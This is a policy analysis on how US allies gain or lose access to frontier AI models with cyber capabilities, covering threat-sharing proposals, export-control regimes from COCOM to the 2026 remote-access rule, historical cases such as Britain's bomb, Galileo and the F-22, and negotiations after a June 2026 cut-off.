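A rival idea would pool much more sensitive information among fewer people. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center where the US government and AI companies would share classified information. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and what their models can do, without handing over logs that identify users. Officials would tell the companies how hostile states and groups are trying to use AI, and could not use the companies' reports to punish them.

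Hersman argues that nobody has a reliable channel for this exchange, and the confusion over the June order supports her. A standing centre with technical staff might have determined how serious Amazon's finding was before anyone cut off foreign users, though the government would still have had to decide what to do about those users.

Hersman's proposed centre would do little for an allied water company. She wants it to start with biological risks, since other bodies already share information about cyber threats. Its cleared staff would be American citizens, and she thinks a fully joint centre with allies would take too long to negotiate. It would instead work through existing links, such as the one between the American and British testing institutes, and might later include the Five Eyes countries if they can manage the export-control problems. Other countries could receive less secret versions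 of its reports, but she expects their knowledge to fall further behind that of Washington and London.

Cyber defence depends more on sharing warnings quickly than on keeping them secret. *After Mythos*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a federal hub under the Director of National Intelligence. The paper argues that restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only if they also get information fast enough to patch their systems. Allies without access to Mythos need information just as quickly, and a classified centre would slow it down because it would have to declassify each warning before sending it to the engineers who install the patch.

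## Export controls that sort countries into tiers

Incident-response teams can send a warning to almost any country, but under export licensing a government decides which countries may have a technology, and sometimes how much of it.

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It grew to seventeen members, and any of them could veto another's request to sell a listed item. COCOM changed how it treated different countries as politics changed, and from 1985 it gave China easier terms than the Soviet Union. The committee closed in 1994.

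CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and is much looser. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each member enforces the restrictions itself, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. No member can veto another's sale. Changing the lists requires consensus, so since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several partners have written some matching controls outside the arrangement.

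### A spyware control that caught defenders

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls aimed at companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, which had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or diverts a program from its normal path to run instructions from outside.

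The controls covered the products that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might then have needed a licence.

The technology control affected defenders. A proof-of-concept exploit usually makes a program run instructions supplied from outside, so a German researcher who explained one to an American software company might have been exporting controlled technology. The exemption for published information did not cover flaws under embargo, which are deliberately kept unpublished.

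In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a strict version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's control on intrusion software. Google warned that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to continue its security research. That year HP withdrew as a sponsor of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate exploits so that vendors can fix them. BIS dropped the draft, and the US government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the control.

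In December 2017 the members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology control. The exemption covers information sent to people in any country who are responsible for fixing a flaw, handling an incident or coordinating that work. The tools themselves are still controlled, so a company that sells attack software to professional testers may need a licence. The United States put its own version of the controls into force only in 2022, with an exception that allows most sales to friendly countries without a licence.

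Mythos probably falls outside the 2013 Wassenaar control, which covers products "specially designed" to produce or run intrusion software, because it is a general-purpose model. A model tuned to write exploits would be a closer case. The 2017 amendment is a useful precedent for AI because it protected defensive work without first deciding which countries deserved protection. But it took four years, a long time for software teams to work under a bad definition.

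### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to sort countries much more ambitiously. On 13 January 2025 it issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups for the sale of advanced AI chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

Officials wanted the rule to replace slow, one-off negotiations with a standard procedure. The Emirati company G42, for example, got Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and partner with Microsoft (Winter-Levy 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*).

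Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Most other countries faced a cap, and states under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy none. Twelve of the fourteen countries that Anthropic reportedly chose for Mythos in June 2026 had been in the unlimited group, and the other two, India and Switzerland, had been in the capped group.

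BIS measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of calculations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a TPP of just under 16,000. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the cap for each middle-group country as 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers could get more by other routes.

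| Route into a capped country | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | Any acceptable buyer, such as a university | About 1,700, outside the cap |
| Country allocation | Buyers without special status | About 50,000 for the whole country |
| Agreement with Washington | Countries that aligned their export controls | Raised the allocation to about 100,000 |
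| National approval | Local companies that met US security terms | About 320,000 per company by the end of 2027 |
| Universal approval | Companies from the US and the favoured group | 7% of the company's worldwide computing power in any one country |

The rule also required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. After a year, companies would have to meet security standards wherever they stored such weights abroad. No model had passed that threshold at the time. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. The control applied to copies of the weights, so a Polish bank could still have sent questions to a model on American servers.

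*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as keeping the capped countries at least a generation behind the leaders. The caps alone would not have done that. A country's cap allowed about 50,000 H100s, which at 40% of their rated speed would complete 10^26 operations in about two months. A capped country would have struggled mainly because many buyers would have split the allocation and newer chips would have used it up faster. CSIS calculated that the same cap covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

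### What the cap meant for Malaysia

Malaysia had the most to lose, according to CSIS. Its data centres had 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and analysts projected about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it designed for the most advanced AI chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, so Malaysia's whole allocation would have drawn about 70 megawatts, or around 4% of the planned AI capacity.

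The other routes could have filled more of those buildings, though on American terms. An agreement with Washington would have doubled the allocation. A Malaysian company with national approval could have installed 320,000 chips, but CSIS expected that applicants would have to show they were cutting Chinese suppliers out of their systems. American cloud companies could also have rented the space, but CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take the company past the 7% limit.

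Few of these limits would have hindered Malaysian cyber defence. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would fit on roughly twenty H100s if each parameter were stored in four bits, plus some more for working memory. The chips in one small order, which required no licence, could therefore have run dozens of copies. The cap was a much greater threat to Malaysia's plan to sell computing power to the region, including to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, than to its ability to check its own software.

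### Allies in the wrong group

Ten EU members were in the favoured group and seventeen were not. The European Commission objected in its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Goods move freely inside the single market, but a German company sending controlled chips to its own data centre in Poland would have had to worry about American re-export rules.

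The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the capped group, including all three Baltic states and Poland, which had backed American security policy more firmly than several countries in the favoured group. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) was still objecting to the split in May.

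American suppliers objected for commercial reasons. Oracle called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry, and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. They also made the strategic argument that capped countries would turn to China. According to Winter-Levy, the administration answered that Chinese companies could not yet export advanced chips in large numbers because they could not meet demand at home. CSIS agreed about chips, but expected capped countries to move towards Chinese open-weight models instead. Chinese companies did go on to lead in open-weight models, but the rule can't have caused that, since BIS never enforced it.

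There were reasonable arguments for the rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that it would stop smuggling, protect model weights and keep training of the most advanced models in the United States and among its allies. The rule would also have let most ordinary orders go through without a licence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. For a country like the UAE, which already needed a licence for every purchase, published quotas would have been an improvement.

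CSIS thought that Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it. Instead, in May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The United States returned to case-by-case bargaining. In August it announced a trade deal with the EU that paired $40 billion of American AI chips with security standards meant to stop the technology leaking to rivals (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). Restrictions on the barred group also changed in January 2026, when a new rule allowed some chips to go to China as long as total shipments of a product there were no more than half of those to American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

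### The AUKUS exemption

Australia and Britain got into a higher tier by changing how they control exports. They are America's partners in AUKUS, the 2021 defence partnership under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines and the three countries cooperate on technologies including AI and cyber. American arms-export rules had long required a licence for most transfers of military technology, even to close allies. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain once it could certify that their controls were comparable to American ones. The department was not ready to do so in April 2024, but certified them in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

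Australia made the larger changes. In March 2024 its parliament passed an act that made it an offence to give controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit. The act also restricted passing on controlled Australian goods and technology once they were abroad, and providing military-related services to foreigners. Offenders face up to ten years in prison. In return, Australian exporters no longer needed permits for most trade with Britain and the United States.

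Universities worried about foreign colleagues and students, so the act exempted fundamental research, and the government exempted citizens of 25 friendly countries from the restriction on sharing inside Australia. The law still brought Australia much closer to the American idea of a deemed export, which the June 2026 order relied on.

Britain relied more on laws it already had. Its National Security Act 2023 had strengthened the penalties for disclosing protected information to help a foreign power. In 2024 the government added a general licence that lets approved companies send listed items to the other two countries without applying each time.

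To use the exemption, companies and agencies in Australia and Britain must also enrol as authorised users. Sensitive items on the excluded-technology list still need a licence, including missile technology, nuclear weapons, chemical agents and some equipment for stealth and countermeasures. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70% of the American exports to Australia that fell under the arms rules.

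AUKUS did not protect Australia or Britain in June 2026 because the Commerce Department, not the State Department, controls exports of commercial AI models. Commerce had also relaxed its licensing for both countries in 2024, but it can still impose a new license requirement on any destination through an is-informed letter. A country can therefore meet one department's conditions for years and still lose access through another.

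### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months, coming into force on 19 November 2026 as an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), with public comments open until January. BIS's announcement (2026) stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS.

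The bureau had long held that remote use, including of rented computing power, is not an export, so Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (only about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo.

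According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator must count linked sites together. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Google can therefore bring chips into a Malaysian industrial park without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned data centre operator in the same park has to apply for one. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export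 rules.

Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, explains that projects that depend on Chinese demand are most at risk. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept a separate American condition, under which chips that US companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. He said it would not accept similar limits on companies from China or anywhere else.

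The rule does not settle the main legal question for states that want hosted models, which is whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, because the licence attaches to chips bound for a data centre. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without wholly abandoning it. The rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Allies now have no published list showing their standing for access to models, and Commerce can still act by letter, as it did in June.

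### What moves a country up

The Diffusion Rule gave capped countries ways to buy more chips, but it set no published test for joining the eighteen favoured countries. CSIS inferred that the unofficial test was whether a country's re-export controls and enforcement matched Washington's. This would explain why Poland was capped despite its loyalty to the United States. AUKUS set a clearer test in law, and Australia met it within nine months of Congress agreeing to it. But Washington also wanted Australia's submarine programme to succeed, and few middle powers can offer anything similar.

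Both schemes reward customs enforcement and distance from China. Neither considers how badly a country needs the technology, or how well its hospitals and power companies protect their logins. That makes some sense for chips, since a buyer can resell them and local customs officers may be the only people able to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Sorting countries into tiers is partly a substitute for that missing information.

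Sorting by country gives crude results. US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, but the new licence requirement also applies to Singapore's honest buyers. A trusted country can also contain an untrustworthy buyer. BIS has had to address this since 2023 by applying its controls to companies across borders, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is located. The November rule extends the same test to customers who never take possession of the chips.

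A supplier of hosted AI has much of the information that chip exporters lack, and can close one customer's account without cutting off the rest of the country. A list of approved countries would not have stopped the vendor breach on the day Mythos launched. The user's security and purpose therefore seem a better basis than nationality for decisions about hosted access, much as they were in Wassenaar's 2017 exemption.

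The recipient's country matters more if a supplier hands over the model weights, because the supplier then has to rely on that state's police, courts and export law to deal with a theft. The AUKUS arrangement, in which a state first changes its law and each company then enrols separately, would suit that case better than a national quota.

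## What allies did when the United States withheld technology

A country that Washington refuses, or puts in a low tier of access, can try to build the technology itself. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a supplier's power to refuse drives even friendly states to duplicate its technology, because they can never fully trust a promise of supply. Their example is Europe's satellite navigation system, built in case the United States ever switched off GPS. Britain's nuclear weapons and Japan's next fighter aircraft also stem at least partly from American refusals. Building the technology improved some of these allies' terms with Washington more than others', and it rarely ended their dependence.

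### Britain's nuclear weapons

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park that this cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. According to UK Defence Journal, the agreement remained little known within the American government, and Roosevelt died the following April. Congress then passed a law that broke the agreement. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Senator Brien McMahon's bill at first offered some international exchange of scientific information. By the time President Truman signed it into law as the McMahon Act in August 1946, it barred Americans from sharing "restricted data", civilian as well as military, with any foreign country.

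Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, partly because the United States had refused to share its nuclear technology. But Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, also wanted a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack" on it, and a government that still saw Britain as a great power might have built one anyway. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament.

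Britain's first nuclear test, in October 1952, did not restore cooperation with the United States. The Americans tested a hydrogen device less than a month later, and one congressman said that exchanging secrets with Britain would be trading "a horse for a rabbit". Congress slightly relaxed its restrictions on nuclear sharing in 1954. Military ties had survived the break in nuclear cooperation, and American bombers had flown from British bases since 1948. Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, argues that the politics of the period make little sense without considering the relationship between the two air forces.

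In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Weeks later President Eisenhower, who had long thought the McMahon Act a mistake, promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change it. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test followed on 8 November, after disappointing attempts earlier that year. Because the promise came before this test, Sputnik probably mattered at least as much as the British bomb. But the amended law let the United States share weapon designs only with a country that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons, and Britain qualified because it had built them. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later (UK Government, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes*, 1958).

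Britain took twelve years to regain American nuclear cooperation, and it then became more dependent on the United States. It soon adopted an American warhead design in place of its own. In 1960 it cancelled its Blue Streak missile and chose an American one, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Prime Minister Macmillan had to persuade President Kennedy to sell him Polaris submarine missiles instead. British submarines now carry American Trident missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy. Salisbury CND's *Nuclear Information Service* (2024), a notice from a disarmament group, reports that the United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear weapon parts between 2020 and 2023.

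The UK Government says in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* that the arrangement cuts costs significantly while leaving the deterrent "operationally independent". That fairly describes the decision to fire, which a British prime minister can take alone, but not the supply of missiles. In July 2024 Britain and the United States removed the agreement's end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). France, which had no such agreement, built its own warheads, missiles and submarines and remains independent, at much greater expense.

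### Europe's Galileo system

The US military built GPS and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the Council* (2004) traces the origin of Europe's own satellite navigation system to a Commission paper of January 1998. The United States had already promised in 1996 to stop degrading the signal within ten years, so the European plan probably had little to do with that change.

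The United States then objected to the plan itself. AFP (2001) reported that in December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to several European defence ministers about Galileo's choice of radio frequencies. GPS was about to get a new encrypted military signal, the M-code, and some Galileo signals would have overlapped with it. In a war, the US Army would want to jam civilian navigation signals around the battlefield to deny them to an enemy, while its own troops kept using the M-code. Jamming the overlapping Galileo signals would also have jammed the M-code.

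By February 2004 the dispute had narrowed to the design of one Galileo signal. Europe preferred the version most accurate for users, and the United States wanted one that kept its power further from the military M-code. Talks in Washington ended without agreement, according to Times Higher Education's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems* (2004). Two days later, Times Higher Education (2004) reported that Europe also wanted the United States to confirm that it would have no veto over future Galileo signals.

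The United States and Europe settled their dispute over Galileo on 26 June 2004. Europe accepted the American signal shape and promised that Galileo would not harm what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) calls the "navigation warfare capabilities" of US and NATO forces. Galileo and GPS would broadcast a common civil signal so that one receiver could use both, and each side would open its market to the other's equipment. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) reports that Europe also got American caesium clocks, which the United States normally kept under extremely tight export control. Neither side could pass the other's technology to a third party without permission. The magazine suspected that this restriction was aimed at China and India, because both were investing in Galileo.

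Europe got technology that Washington had been withholding about twelve years before Galileo offered any service. It had leverage because Galileo, once in orbit, could have interfered with something the Pentagon needed. Building Galileo was slow and expensive. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and the EU had spent more than €10 billion by the time the first services began in 2016. The encrypted service for governments, which matters most if the United States ever denies access to GPS, was still approaching initial operation in July 2026, according to *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (Mitchell, 2026).

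Ordinary users no longer depend on the United States for satellite navigation. A phone in Madrid now uses both GPS and Europe's Galileo, and could still find its position if either failed.

### The British system that never flew

Britain helped pay for Galileo and built parts of it, but by leaving the EU it lost its place in the encrypted service that its forces had been due to use. The Defence Ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Britain should not rely on the service without full involvement in its development, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018). Joining with neighbours to avoid depending on Washington still leaves a country dependent on those neighbours, and in this case Europe set the terms.

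In December 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, announced that Britain would explore building its own navigation satellites. Defence Online (2018) described a system with open and encrypted signals that could guide military drones and run energy networks. The government set aside £92 million for the design work. By 2020 the *Daily Telegraph* put the full cost at £5 billion (Tyson 2020, *UK government reboots independent GPS plans*). The government closed the programme that September, after 18 months. It had spent £64 million, according to The New World's *Government wasted £64 million on post-Brexit GPS scheme before it was abandoned*.

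Britain could give up on its own satellite navigation system because it still had American signals. In Inside GNSS's *The Rocky Road to a UK GNSS*, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation said that, as he understood it, Brexit did not affect British forces' use of encrypted GPS. That left Britain relying on GPS, the dependence Europe had built Galileo to avoid. Janes reported that in 2022 Parliament's Defence Committee called Britain a "third-rank space power" and complained that the government was no closer to a replacement.

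The government has since chosen a more modest plan. Its September 2026 space strategy estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion for a day and £7.64 billion for a week. RNTF, a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, reproduces the relevant chapter in *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026). Britain is spending £248 million on a national centre that keeps accurate time and £71 million on eLoran, a network of ground transmitters that receivers can use when satellites fail. Together these cost about a sixteenth of the £5 billion estimate. They could keep phone networks and ports running at home, but they will not guide a British ship in the Pacific.

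### Japan and the F-22

The United States designed the F-22 stealth fighter to defeat Soviet aircraft. In 1998 Congress barred the government from spending money to approve its sale to any foreign country, a ban known as the Obey Amendment. By 2007 Japan was interested in the F-22, and its air force considered buying as many as 50, according to National Security Journal.

*Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery, 2009) set out for Congress the arguments for and against a sale. A sale would keep American factories open and let the two air forces work together using the same equipment. Japan had no record of passing on imported technology. But Japanese personnel had leaked secret data about the American Aegis naval weapon system in 2002, and some Americans saw Japan as an economic rival that might put F-22 technology into its own products. China and South Korea might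 respond by buying more aircraft, and other friendly countries would ask to buy the F-22 too.

The Pentagon would presumably have wanted to export a less capable F-22, while Japan wanted one close to the original and preferably a share in making it. General Norton Schwartz, the US Air Force chief, said that preparing the aircraft for export, even to "as trusted a partner as Japan", would be very expensive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*. In 2009 Japan was reportedly willing to pay for the changes, but Congress kept the export ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2013) notes that Congress was still renewing the ban after the factory had finished the last aircraft.

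When the United States would not sell it the F-22, Japan bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter designed for export from the start. It also worked on its own designs and flew an experimental stealth aircraft in 2016. In 2018 Reuters reported that Lockheed Martin, which makes both American fighters, planned to offer Japan a combination of the two. Japan's own work may have won it this better offer, but the offer came about a decade after Japan had sought the F-22, and Japan turned it down. It wanted an aircraft it could modify without asking anyone, and in December 2022 it agreed to develop one with Britain and Italy.

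The three partners want the new fighter in service by 2035, about 28 years after Japan first showed interest in the F-22. In July 2026 they signed a £4.6 billion contract covering only 18 months of design work, and Britain alone has committed £8.6 billion over four years, according to Kington (2026) in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*. Earlier that year, the companies had to work on £686 million of stopgap funding because the British budget was late. Japan's prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain over the delay. Japan will have more say over this aircraft than over an American one, but its air defence now depends partly on British funding. Until 2035 it will rely on the F-35, which needs American parts and software.

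### Allies that bought the next best thing

All three examples involve rich states, or groups of them, with strong industries. Most allies that Washington refused did not build a substitute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* lists Australia, Israel and Japan as interested in the F-22. Australia and Israel bought the F-35, and neither started a stealth fighter programme of its own. Canada was also a partner in the wartime atomic work but never built a bomb.

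This weakens the argument that refusal leads allies to build their own versions. Refusal, or the fear of it, gave Britain, Europe and Japan a reason to build, but each also wanted prestige, industrial jobs or control over its own weapons. Allies without those motives, or without the money, mostly took the best substitute on offer. This often suited Washington. It protected its most sensitive technology by refusing to export the F-22, and still sold Japan, Australia and Israel large numbers of other American aircraft.

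### Why a late copy of an AI model is worth less

Britain's first bomb came seven years after America's but still helped Britain qualify for the 1958 agreement. A Galileo satellite that enters service ten years late gives a position just as good as an earlier one would have. AI models lose their advantage much faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from eighteen months before. A country that finished its own model eighteen months late could be defending itself with a much weaker tool than its attackers have.

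Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a national model that matched the leaders of two years ago would need roughly an eighth as much computing as they did. Such a model could still check code too sensitive to send abroad, which is one reason several governments are now paying for national models. Galileo could have disrupted an American military signal, but a trailing national model would not interfere with anything the Pentagon uses, so it would probably win few concessions from Washington.

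Private ownership of AI also makes American promises harder to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers have legal duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. Even if a company and Washington both gave assurances, a future Congress could override them, as an earlier one did with the Hyde Park agreement.

If the fighter case is a guide, most allies that lose access to American AI models will look for the best available substitute before they try to build their own. The substitute for the F-22 was another American aircraft, but the best available AI model that Washington cannot switch off is currently likely to be a Chinese open-weight one.

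## Attempts since June 2026 to agree rules for allied access

Building a substitute takes years, so allied governments have also tried to negotiate. They want to know who qualifies for the best American models, how much warning they would get before another cut-off, and whom they could appeal to. Since June 2026 the subject has come up at a G7 summit, at a meeting of Five Eyes ministers and in talks between Brussels and Washington. Allies have received some encouraging statements, but no promise that would have kept a foreign user connected on 12 June.

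### Evian and Ankara

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026) reports that at the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They talked about approving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. If Canada were approved as a country, a Canadian water utility might get access more or less automatically. If companies were approved one at a time, the utility would have to convince Americans that its logins were safe, and Ottawa would have little say.

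The leaders did not adopt the scheme. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that their joint statement promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders also met the heads of the AI companies, but according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, little came of that meeting except news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. That could help allies indirectly, because the June dispute was about how serious such a flaw was. Lutnick's exemption for Mythos 5, nine days after the summit, covered only American institutions.

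At their July summit in Ankara, NATO's leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models", alongside a plan for a shared military cloud (*The Ankara Summit Declaration*, 2026). They did not specify whose models, or what would happen if the supplier's government switched them off. They also promised to keep removing barriers to defence trade among allies, but did not connect that promise to AI. The Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* puts the cloud and the models next on the alliance's agenda and warns that agreement on them may be harder to reach.

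### The European Commission's blueprint

On 7 July, the European Commission complained in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the availability of frontier models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". Its main response will be a blueprint, written with ENISA, on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills.

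The blueprint should set separate criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It should also set security requirements for users and create a common procedure for reaching eligible organisations. Developers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations that already have a model would share what they learn. The Commission promised the blueprint for the last quarter of 2026, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

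Developers will not have to follow the blueprint. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Anthropic could therefore keep its own three tiers. It might still have some reason to cooperate, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks, and the code of practice under the act lists staged access as one way to do so. A developer that followed the blueprint could cite that as evidence of compliance.

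The blueprint should also include contingency measures for when a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. No other government text agreed since June includes plans for a repeat of the order. The Commission has not specified the measures, but an obvious one would be to keep a weaker model running on computers in Europe. The Commission also aims in the plan to let organisations run AI models for cyber defence on its AI Factories, a network of publicly funded computing centres. It will also look into buying access to frontier models jointly with member states.

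The plan's testing platform, also due by the end of the year, will not itself give participants access to models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre will provide a controlled environment, including simulated industrial networks, but participants bring their own model accounts and tools and pay their own costs. A water operator that already has Mythos could test it on a replica of its pumps, but an operator without it could test only weaker models.

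Critics see Brussels' AI cybersecurity plan as a typical European reflex to produce paperwork (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). That complaint is fair about access, where Brussels can only make recommendations, but less fair about the contingency measures, which Europe can prepare without anyone's permission.

Brussels and Washington also began discussing a technology dialogue. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States in early July to settle the dialogue's scope, how often it would meet and at what level. The agenda was expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cyber security. Commission spokesman Regnier said in advance that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The dialogue does not appear to have produced any agreement on access.

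### The unpublished American framework

The American process that matters most to allies comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which also set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government a voluntary preview of up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose together with officials. Even an ally chosen as a trusted partner could therefore get access a month after American agencies.

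The order directs CISA to make covered models easier to get, where appropriate, for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but makes no similar provision for anyone abroad. It also creates no enforceable rights, so no institution, American or foreign, could sue for access under it.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and went through it with invited companies. The White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It is unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, which makes it hard for allies to prepare applications. The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

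Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open-weight models. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies take part instead of a single office, which would make it harder for an allied embassy to find out who decided what.

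The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers do not take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that companies cannot really refuse. Its main evidence is OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6, which the government approved for a broad launch about twelve days after the limited release began. The wait was short, but a foreign customer could not have known in June how long it would last.

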